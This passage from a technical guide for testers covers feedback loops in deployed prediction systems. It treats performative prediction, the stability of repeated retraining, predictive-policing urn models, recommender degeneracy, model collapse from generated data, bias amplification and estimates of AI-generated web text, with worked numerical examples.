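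Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations, in which harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects and sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC. How often this happens in real hospitals is unknown, partly because acting on a wrong prediction can erase the evidence that it was wrong. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss comatose patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. These patients die whether or not the prediction was right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If the technology improves, the hospital may never find out that the excluded patients could now benefit, because none of them receive it.

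Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A developer who reports high accuracy after release has therefore not shown that anyone is better off.

### From existing users to future ones

Even a careful measurement on current users may not hold for new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. Drivers in both places react to the model's predictions, and they may react differently. In the worst case, the test drivers behave in ways that confirm the predictions while everyone else does the opposite, so the model performs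 very well in the test and then fails after release.

The researchers derive limits on how much worse a model can do on the whole population than on the sample. These limits depend on the sample size, as usual, and also on the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. A larger sample doesn't remove the second part if the same share of people respond. A job centre that uses its predictions to help more people may therefore do more good, but its records become a less reliable guide to new clients.

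The researchers illustrate the calculation with 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had at least one change in their records. The resulting limit on the extra error was about 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, of which sampling contributed only 0.01. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a total error of 0.69, so a limit of 0.3 would still allow a serious failure. This limit is a worst case, and the actual extra error could be far smaller. The researchers stress that this is only an illustration, because a proper application would need records of past predictions, which are rarely available.

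They advise keeping the model trained before anyone reacted and using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond. This gives the tightest guarantee, although a retrained model might be more accurate in practice. The guarantee also assumes a random sample of the population. Volunteers for a beta test may trust the app more than other drivers do, which would make their response rate a poor estimate of everyone else's.

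### Checks before trusting a dataset

Suppose a lender gives a tester records of 50,000 past loans and argues that its new default model is safe to release because it predicts their outcomes well. The tester should first find out how the records were produced. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends specifying how a hospital model will be used, examining what generated its inputs and outcomes, and testing it under matching conditions. A sepsis model, for example, might rely on a blood test that doctors order only once they suspect sepsis, and be of little use before then. For the loans, the tester needs to know which model or loan officer set each interest rate, and on what date, and should ask for the prediction behind each decision. The records can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

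Next, she can group similar borrowers and count how many received each interest rate. If all 2,000 borrowers with scores between 600 and 620 paid 12%, the file contains no direct evidence about charging them 9%. If 300 of them paid 9%, she should find out why. The comparison is fair if a lottery decided who got the lower rate, but not if a loan officer did, because the officer may have favoured people who seemed reliable in ways the file doesn't record. If the new model would set rates outside the range in the file, she needs separate evidence for those rates.

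She can then recalculate the model's error, and the harm measure if possible, under several assumed strengths of feedback. Schmitt suggests reporting the results as a curve across levels of adoption. In his example, the preferred forecaster changes at an adoption level of 0.444. If the lender can show from other evidence that its feedback is well below the point where the preference changes, the stored data are adequate for choosing between the models. If it doesn't know how strong its feedback is, it shouldn't choose a model on a good historical score alone.

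A developer who is still collecting outcomes to train on has a better option, which is to run the test for feedback proposed in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) during the collection. The test is inspired by randomised trials. Before there is a model to release, it could reveal that predictions affect outcomes.

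## Calculating where repeated retraining leads

Schmitt's formula gives the error of one model after one release. Most developers then retrain on the new data and release again, and a tester can sometimes calculate where this leads before anyone tries it. The calculation requires a description of how the data change in response to each model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls this description the distribution map. Prediction is performative when the released model changes the distribution of the data it predicts.

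### The distribution map and the stable point

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people act on that model. If nobody reacts to the model, D(θ) is the same for every θ. For a lender, D(θ) covers how applicants present themselves and how many of them default at the interest rates they get.

The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a case z. Performative risk, which is the same thing as deployment risk, is then

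PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

This is hard to minimise because θ appears twice, so a change to the model changes both the predictions and the cases. Retraining avoids the difficulty by treating the latest data as fixed:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ(t))

A stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it brings about.

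Suppose a video app predicts how many minutes a night its teenage users will watch after midnight, and sends more notifications when the prediction is higher. The model predicts the same number of minutes, θ, for every user. When θ is 0, the app sends no notifications and the teenagers watch for 10 minutes on average. Each predicted minute adds ε minutes to that average, making it 10 + εθ. Retraining sets θ to the latest average.

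If ε is 0.5 and the first model predicts 0, successive retrainings give predictions of 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, which approach 20. The stable point is 20 because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If ε is 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing until they reach a limit the formula omits, such as the length of the night. In general, the stable point is 10/(1 − ε), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by ε. When ε is 1.2, the stable point is −50, but each retraining moves the prediction further from it.

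### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

- **ε** is the sensitivity, the most that the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. They measure the movement by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another if work is the amount of probability moved times the distance.
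- **γ** is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best fit, so the data pin the parameters down firmly.
- **β** limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. It has nothing to do with the β in Schmitt's model.

The proof compares two models whose parameters differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most εβ, and their best fits therefore differ by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, every retraining brings the two models closer together. In the video example, the loss is the squared error, for which β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. When feedback pushes the other way, ε is negative and its absolute value must be below 1. With ε at −1.2, successive retrainings give 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.9, and the swings keep growing.

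If any one of these requirements is not met, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. Real systems often have similar cut-offs. For example, a school may give extra help to students whose predicted scores fall below a certain level. A tester should therefore look for cut-offs before relying on the condition.

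A system that fails the condition may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scored 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, each of whom could adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. In one version, the bank moved its model a small step at a time instead of refitting it fully. None of the sensitivities they tried was low enough to guarantee convergence for this version, yet the model converged at low sensitivities and diverged at high ones.

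The condition is also a poor fit for neural networks, because their loss usually lacks the required curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution map depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which is sensible because people react to predictions and never see the parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) requires no limit on sensitivity. It covers "no-regret" learning methods, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the developer picks at random from all the models released along the way, the mixture is approximately stable. However, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that this takes many releases, which could be feasible for a feed that updates every few minutes but not for a credit model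 that changes once a year.

### Settling, fitting well and doing no harm

With ε at 0.5, the video app settles at an average of 20 minutes of viewing after midnight, which it predicts exactly. That is twice as long as its users would watch without notifications. If the tester had set a limit of 15 minutes, the app would exceed it with its second retrained model and stay above it. Convergence and a good fit are therefore not evidence of safety. The stable point is useful because the tester can calculate the harm measure there.

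A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of heads of 0.5 + θX, and the actual probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX. The model is stable at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but its performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, these are about 0.14 and 0.25. For coins with X = +1, the stable model predicts heads 64.3% of the time, and heads comes up exactly that often. The lowest-risk model predicts 75%, but heads comes up 67.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.225 against 0.230, because its exaggerated predictions push the coins further from 50–50 and make them easier to predict. If heads meant defaulting on a loan, a lender that minimised performative risk would cause more defaults among its riskier borrowers, and fewer among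 the rest, than one that used the stable model. Neither model is guaranteed to be harmless, though Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds lie close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is sharply curved.

### Forecasting patrols with an urn

For an allocation system, the tester can use the urn model, in which each recorded crime makes another patrol to the same district more likely. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the crime records start with 6 incidents in A and 4 in B. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share of patrols sent to A follows a Beta(6,4) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.6.

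The forecast is therefore a range of outcomes. A has a 27% chance of ending up with more than 70% of the patrols for good, and B has a 25% chance of ending up with more than A. The split has only about a 20% chance of ending within 5 percentage points of equal. Luck matters most at the start, when one new record can change the shares by several points. Each later record changes them less, so the split settles near where the early records left it. Because the districts have equal crime, records then arrive in the same proportions as the patrols and seem to confirm whatever split the system has reached.

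A longer history lets the tester forecast the gap more precisely, but it doesn't make the gap any more justified. With 60 and 40 incidents on file, the standard deviation of A's long-run share falls from about 15 percentage points to 5, while the average stays at 60%.

In the earlier example of districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records and we ignore chance, the second district's share of patrols rises from 50% to 62% by the time the file holds about 16,000 records. Collecting that many records would take about four centuries at one visit a day, or about four years at 100 visits a day. Reaching a share of 90% would take more than a trillion records. A tester who reported only the long-run result would mislead a city that plans to replace the software in five years.

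The drift is faster when the rates are further apart. It is also faster when the system discards old records, because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two neighbourhoods in Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted after every round. The patrols converged on the busier neighbourhood within the 1,000 simulated days, although it had only 56.7% of the incidents.

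Their correction discards some of the records that patrols generate, dropping a larger share from districts that police visit more often. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of recording a crime. The patrols add 90 records for A and 10 for B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves 9 for each, which correctly shows that the districts are alike. Keeping every record but giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts would waste less data. Neither adjustment is needed for crimes that residents report.

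With this filter, the simulated patrols moved towards the true crime shares. The filter also worked on a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without any change to the program. In 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's allocations fluctuated around the true shares.

The correction assumes that officers in both districts find crime at its true rate. If the same amount of drug dealing happens outdoors in A and indoors in B, officers might find twice as much of it in A, and the corrected system would then send A twice as many patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if this assumption is false. The correction also assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime, which is a policy choice.

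### Forecasting what a ranking does to interests

When an algorithm ranks items for users, their interests can also drift without limit. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in each item by a positive or negative number. Typically, a click raises the number and seeing the item without clicking lowers it. They call the interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting value. In the weak form, it may keep returning to near that value, while in the strong form it eventually stays away.

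They prove that strong degeneracy follows if the recommender keeps showing the item, each change in interest has a limited size, and interest that is already extreme tends to grow more extreme by at least some minimum amount. Suppose that the probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^−m), where m is the user's interest, and that each showing raises m by 0.01 if she clicks and lowers it by 0.01 if she doesn't. A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by 0.0046 on average. After about 280 showings it reaches 3, and she clicks 95% of the time. A user who starts at −1 falls to −3 in the same number of showings, and then clicks 5% of the time.

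A better recommender can make this happen faster. Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time. Interests moved fastest under an idealised recommender that always chose the items whose appeal grew most with clicks, and second fastest under one that knew the user's current interests exactly. They moved more slowly under two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random recommendations.

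Exploration means showing items other than the apparent favourites to learn about them. It usually slows degeneration by spreading showings over more items, but it can also speed degeneration up by helping the system discover which items hook the user most strongly. With a fixed catalogue, the system has to keep showing at least one item indefinitely. Jiang and colleagues suggest steadily adding new items so that the system can limit how often it shows any one of them.

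These results depend on how people's interests change, which Jiang and colleagues admit is usually unknown. Their model has a single user and treats items as independent. If people get bored, their interest in a familiar topic would tend to fall once it was high, and the strong theorem would no longer apply. Field studies of echo chambers also disagree with one another. The theory is mainly useful for identifying what to test, namely whether another click still increases the interest of someone who is already keen.

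### Strong feedback with a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about rankings. He assumes that the average outcome for an item is

α × signal + b × prediction

The signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and b is the strength of the feedback. With squared error, retraining from an arbitrary start converges if and only if b is between −1 and 1, and the limit is the signal multiplied by α/(1 − b).

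Suppose α is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so the outcome depends mostly on what the platform predicted. Video A has a quality of 2 and video B a quality of 1, but the platform starts by predicting 1 for A and 3 for B. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error. After ten retrainings B is still slightly ahead, and A overtakes it on the eleventh. The predictions converge to the true qualities.

For stronger feedback, Hardt proves that either of two changes to the training can restore convergence. The developer can add a penalty for large predictions, with weight δ, and retraining then converges if the size of b is below 1 + δ. The developer can also rescale the predictions to the same overall size after each retraining. This works for positive feedback of any strength, but convergence slows as the feedback gets stronger. Both methods recover the ranking of items by signal, but not the right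 absolute numbers.

That guarantee about ranking requires the feedback to be equally strong for every item. Suppose the signal contributes 0.2 to video A's outcome and 0.1 to B's, but the feedback strength b is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B because B's sensational title makes promotion more effective. Without a penalty or rescaling, A settles at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and B at 0.1/0.1 = 1, so B ranks above A despite its weaker signal. A signal can also be stable without being good for anyone. For example, if users have always had an appetite for gory videos, retraining will detect it.

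Hardt's conclusion differs from that of the urn model, where a small advantage grows until it takes everything, because the two systems learn from different quantities. The urn counts records, so more visits to a district raise its count. Hardt's model estimates the average outcome for each item, so showing an item more often provides more data about it but doesn't in itself raise its prediction. A tester should therefore find out whether an allocation system learns from totals or rates. Learning from rates prevents this runaway growth only if every district or item keeps supplying some data, which Hardt also assumes.

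### Whether self-influencing events can be predicted

All of these calculations assume a particular form of feedback. Economists and sociologists long debated whether anyone can predict social events when people respond to the predictions. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct forecast can exist even when people react to it, but they did not show how to find one efficiently.

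Perdomo's 2025 paper gives a method for producing a forecaster that approximately passes every check in a set the tester chooses in advance, such as whether the predictions are right on average for each age group. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. Outcomes may respond to predictions in any way, including sudden jumps at a cut-off, but they must stay within a fixed range. The predictions also can't affect who turns up or what their features are, so the method doesn't cover the sampling loops described earlier. The forecaster has to choose at random among the models produced during training.

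His main example shows why randomness is necessary and why the guarantee means little by itself. Suppose an event is 1 percentage point more likely than forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point less likely than forecast when it is higher. No fixed forecast is right. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher forecast is right on average, and passes every check that doesn't distinguish between two almost identical forecasts. But its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example.

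If the event is a patient's return to hospital, a forecast of 0% leads to a 1% chance of return and a forecast of 100% leads to a 99% chance. Both forecasts have an error of only 0.01, so a tester can't use accuracy to determine which one is good for the patient.

### What to measure before forecasting

To make any of these forecasts, the tester needs to know how the system retrains, including how often, how much old data it keeps, and whether it penalises large predictions. She also needs the starting records, the share of data that comes from outside the loop, and an estimate of what would happen without the model. The hardest input to obtain is the sensitivity, which she needs for each important group or type of item and across the whole range of predictions that retraining might produce, because a response that is weak at the current predictions could be much stronger at later ones.

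The video example shows what happens if she guesses:

| Sensitivity (ε) | Prediction after three retrainings | Stable point | Retrainings needed to come within 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24.4 | 50 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 100 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 200 | 90 |
| 1.05 | 31.5 | Never reached | – |

After three retrainings, the predictions differ by at most about 7 minutes, but the first system will settle at 50 minutes and the last will never settle. A guess that fits the early data well can therefore be useless as a long-term forecast, especially when ε is close to 1.

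If a tester can't determine the sensitivity from logs, three successive models can be enough to calculate the stable point, as Hardt shows. In the first version of the video example, the models predicted 0, 10 and 15. The second change was half the first, so ε is 0.5 and the stable point is 20, which the tester can calculate without further retraining.

This shortcut fails if the world changes between retrainings. Suppose school holidays raise the baseline from 10 minutes to 12 after the first retraining. The models will predict 0, 10 and 17, so the tester will estimate ε as 0.7 and forecast a stable point of 33. The true sensitivity is still 0.5, and if the higher baseline lasts, the app will settle at 24.

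Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Perdomo and colleagues prove that with enough data in each round, retraining gets close to the stable point and stays there, but the amount of data their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops a framework for statistical inference about the stable point under repeated retraining. The tester should run the calculation at both ends of the plausible range for the sensitivity and compare the harm measure at each. If retraining converges at one end and diverges at the other, she needs better measurements before she can make a forecast.

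## Testing models trained on generated data

Sampling error only made forecasts less precise in the calculations so far, but it can cause the drift itself when a text model trains on generated data. With unlimited data, a model that reproduced its training text perfectly would be a stable point, because its successor would learn exactly the same thing from its outputs. Real datasets are finite, so each generation of models learns from a slightly distorted sample of the previous generation's output. Model collapse occurs if these distortions build up until the models lose quality or variety.

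### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one sentence in a dataset of a million contains a certain fact. A model learns the dataset perfectly, so it states the fact once per million sentences on average. If its developer generates a million new sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those sentences cannot learn it. If the fact survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation, and the chance that it disappears within ten generations is 84%. A fact that started in 100 sentences would almost certainly survive all ten.

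In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) regard this sampling error as the main cause of collapse. They give two other causes, a model too simple to represent the data and biases in the training procedure. They distinguish early collapse, when a model starts to lose rare cases, from late collapse, when its outputs barely resemble the original data and usually vary much less.

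The bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, shows how the errors compound. Draw 100 numbers from a curve with a variance of 1, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 fresh numbers from that curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because the sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, this estimate is 1% too low on average. After t fits, the expected variance is

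(1 − 1/100)^t

which is about 37% of the original after 100 fits.

If we keep all the earlier numbers and refit to the whole collection, only 1/k of the numbers are new at the kth fit. The new numbers then move the mean only 1/k as far, and the expected loss of variance is k² times smaller. The expected variance after t fits is

(1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/(100 × 2²)) × … × (1 − 1/(100 × t²))

This is about 98% after 100 fits, and it stays above 98% however long the process continues.

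Correcting the 1% bias doesn't prevent collapse when fresh numbers replace the old ones. The average variance across many runs stays at 1, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any single run tends to zero with probability 1. For example, a variance that rises or falls by half with equal probability doesn't change on average, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of it. With 100 numbers per fit, the median run loses almost two-thirds of its variance in 100 fits, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Testers should therefore look at individual runs as well as the average.

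Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance halves after 69 fits if each fit uses 100 numbers, but after about 690,000 fits if each uses a million. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise concludes that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions when samples are large.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

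Shumailov and colleagues produced the first prominent result with language models. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small model with 125 million parameters, on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. They then gave it blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had it predict the next 64, and used the predictions as the training set for the next generation. They repeated this for up to nine generations, in five separate runs.

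Fine-tuning on the real text reduced the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. This comparison isn't entirely clean, because the models given original data also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

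Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not throw away all their old data whenever they train a new model. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each generation produced a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. Test error rose over the generations for every model when the new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Because accumulation also gives later models more data, the team also tested replacing all earlier data with a generated dataset that grew over the generations. Error still rose, but more slowly.

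They also proved a result for linear regression. If the first model has an error of 1, the nth model has an error of n with replacement, but only

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

with accumulation. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the errors are 100 and 1.63.

The experiments have two weaknesses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so even the "real" data were generated, and simple stories probably contain few rare cases to lose. In a separate experiment with images of faces, accumulating data slowed but did not stop the rise in error, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

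Keeping all the data also means that the training set grows with each generation. To limit the computation needed, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a subset of fixed size. Performance worsened gradually, without the explosive decline that occurs when new data replace the old.

### What counts as collapse

In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three are about average error rising catastrophically, rising at all, or rising without limit. Four are about outputs losing variety, blurring categories together, omitting rare cases, or including things the real data never would. The eighth is about extra data improving the model less than it should.

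The definition of collapse can reverse a test's conclusion. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average error will not explode if real and generated data accumulate together. They also expect models to lose some rare cases, but they don't know how many or how quickly. Their reasoning is sound, but several of them also co-wrote the papers on accumulation, so those papers don't independently confirm their view.

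Other researchers are more alarmed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is consistent with the bound on accumulated error, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. Testing for this requires a comparison model trained only on human data.

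Accumulation may also fail if an earlier step discards something important. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) analyses a procedure that first selects which variables to use and then fits a model to them. Accumulation protects this procedure only if the selection step keeps the right variables and the later fit meets the conditions for bounded error.

Given these disagreements, "no model collapse" is too vague for a safety claim. A developer should state which quantity stayed within which limit and for how many generations.

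### When generated data amplify a bias

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto show that whether retraining amplifies a model's biases depends on whether its outputs behave like samples from its training data.

Suppose a dataset has 300 photos of women who work in hospitals, with 200 labelled as nurses and 100 as doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label everyone a nurse. If users post 300 more photos with its labels, the share labelled as nurses in the combined data rises from 67% to 83%. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would leave the share at about 67%. But the first model is right 67% of the time and the second only 56%, so a developer who selects for accuracy would choose the one that amplifies the bias.

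Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the amplification. Let δ be the largest expected gap between the rate of some feature in a model's training data and the rate in its outputs. If each round adds m human examples and k generated ones, the bias can never move further from its original level than

δ × (m + k)/m

The multiplier is 2 if half the new examples are generated, and 5 if 80% are. The proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, and that the model's outputs don't change which photos or prompts people supply.

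Their experiments mostly follow this pattern. An image classifier trained on a dataset with 50% dogs had a small initial gap, and its share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds with 80% generated labels. Another model labelled photos of activities, such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. It labelled 90% of them as women at first and 97% after 16 rounds. For activities with mostly men, the labels shifted towards men, so an overall average could have hidden both changes.

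For text, the generation method mattered most. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, and counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled from its more likely next words, the average number of quotation marks per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the predicted limit. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, so their results may exaggerate the loss of variety under ordinary sampling.

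To check for this problem, the tester should measure the harm in the training data and in the model's outputs for the same prompts, separately for each group. She should use the generation settings users will get, and she also needs the number of human and generated examples added in each round. If 10% of the training examples contain a slur and 11% of the outputs do, the gap is 1 percentage point, and with 80% generated data the formula gives a limit of 5 points. She should treat this as a rough guide and measure the gap again after each retraining, because the first model's gap may understate δ.

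### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting generated data may not reveal everything that a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one such effect subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. Although the data never mentioned cats, the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal and replied with cat puns.

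Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public parameters. Another team reproduced it with a small Google model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect may not occur in ordinary training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

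A liking for cats is harmless, but harmful traits might pass from teacher to student in the same way. Removing text that mentions the trait would not have helped here, because the numbers never mentioned cats, so a tester has to test the student's behaviour. A second student, trained on numbers the same teacher produced without the cat instruction, would show how often the model favours cats anyway.

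### How much web text is generated

The share of generated text in training data affects all these risks. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive and major source of training text. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 33% for English-only pages, 17% for pages with no English, and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages.

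The English figure is over three times the 10% that the Pew Research Center found a month earlier. The definitions differ, since Visokay and colleagues count pages that AI merely edited. They also correct for detector errors, while Pew reported the share that its detector flagged. The correction follows from simple arithmetic:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

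Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages as machine-generated, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5% and a detection rate of 72%. The true share of generated pages is then (20 − 4.5)/(72 − 4.5), or 23%. If the detection rate is really 60%, the true share is 28%.

The detection rate is hard to measure because it requires text whose origin is known. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught about 72% of fully generated English text in one benchmark but only 36% of generated text in other languages, and the non-English examples came from models dating from about 2023. False alarms are easier to measure, and on pages from before 2022 the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. For pages with English text, the team added a second detector that works on a different principle, so their estimate depends less on one company's technology than those of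 the two earlier studies did.

These errors also limit what a filter can do. If 240 of 1,000 English pages are generated, a filter with a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5% removes about 173 of them, along with 34 human pages. The generated share falls from 24% to about 8%. On bilingual pages, the same filter would remove more than a quarter of the human writing. In an older test described in *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native writers. Detectors have improved since then, but a filter that removes one group's writing can cause the loss of rare cases it is meant to prevent.

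A developer's dataset can contain far more or less generated text than the web does, because developers filter what they collect, repeat some sources and deliberately add generated examples. The tester should ask for records of those additions and run detectors on a random sample of the rest.

### Running the test

With an estimate of the generated share, the tester can run the loop at small scale:

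1. She sets aside human-written test data, preferably from before 2022, and removes it from all training sets. She marks the rare cases, such as facts that appear fewer than ten times in the training data, and the groups whose errors she will track.
2. She trains a small model on human data and generates a new dataset with the settings that the real product will use.
3. She builds the next training set in each of the ways shown below, trains a new model on each, and repeats for about ten generations.
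4. She runs each version several times with different random seeds, because a single run can differ greatly from the average.

| Version | Training data for each generation | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | Human text, in the same amount as the version it is compared with | Change that the loop didn't cause |
| Replace | Only the newest generated text | A pessimistic case |
| Accumulate | All human and generated text so far | Whether old data limit the damage |
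| Fixed size | A random subset of all text so far | The effect of a limited training budget |
| Filtered | All text so far, minus whatever a detector flags | Whether the filter helps, and which groups' text it removes |

She should also vary how much new human text each generation receives, covering the whole plausible range for the real system. If an estimated 25% to 40% of the text is generated, she could test generated shares of 20%, 40% and 60%, with the highest allowing for growth.

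Filtering can also mean selecting good examples instead of removing generated ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes generating many candidate instructions, choosing a small set of them, and having a strong, verified labeller answer those. A test of such a system should include the labeller, because it brings in information from outside the loop.

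At every generation, the tester records the average loss, the share of rare facts that the model still gets right, the error for each group, and the gap between outputs and training data. Average loss alone can mislead. If the error falls from 10% to 9% for a group that supplies 95% of the test cases but rises from 10% to 20% for everyone else, the overall error still falls from 10% to 9.55%.

### From small models to large ones

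Most of the language models in these experiments had 125 million parameters or fewer, which makes them far smaller than current commercial systems. The theory of sampling error suggests that large models should collapse more slowly because they train on far more data. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that in a simple model of repeated sampling, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse. A small model may also have learned so few rare facts that it has little to lose, in which case finding little loss would not be evidence about a model that has learned many.

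The tester can run the procedure at three or four sizes and see whether the damage grows or shrinks with size. If it grows, the small-scale result isn't an upper limit for the full system. Even a consistent trend could change at sizes too large for her to test, so she should report the largest size she tried.

Small tests tend to use one family of models, while the web contains text from many. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of training on such a mix. Most tests also feed every output back into training, whereas people select and edit what appears on the web. Their choices could remove errors or favour the same few styles, and the tester can't find out which without including people in the test.

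## Simulating people and algorithm together

A simulation tests an algorithm with simulated users, so it puts no real people at risk. The tester writes rules for how these users respond to the algorithm, connects them to the algorithm or a stand-in for it, and runs the two together for many rounds. The retraining calculations described the population as a whole, but a simulation can follow each person separately, so it can include people who get bored, copy their friends or leave. Its results depend on the tester's rules, which may be wrong.

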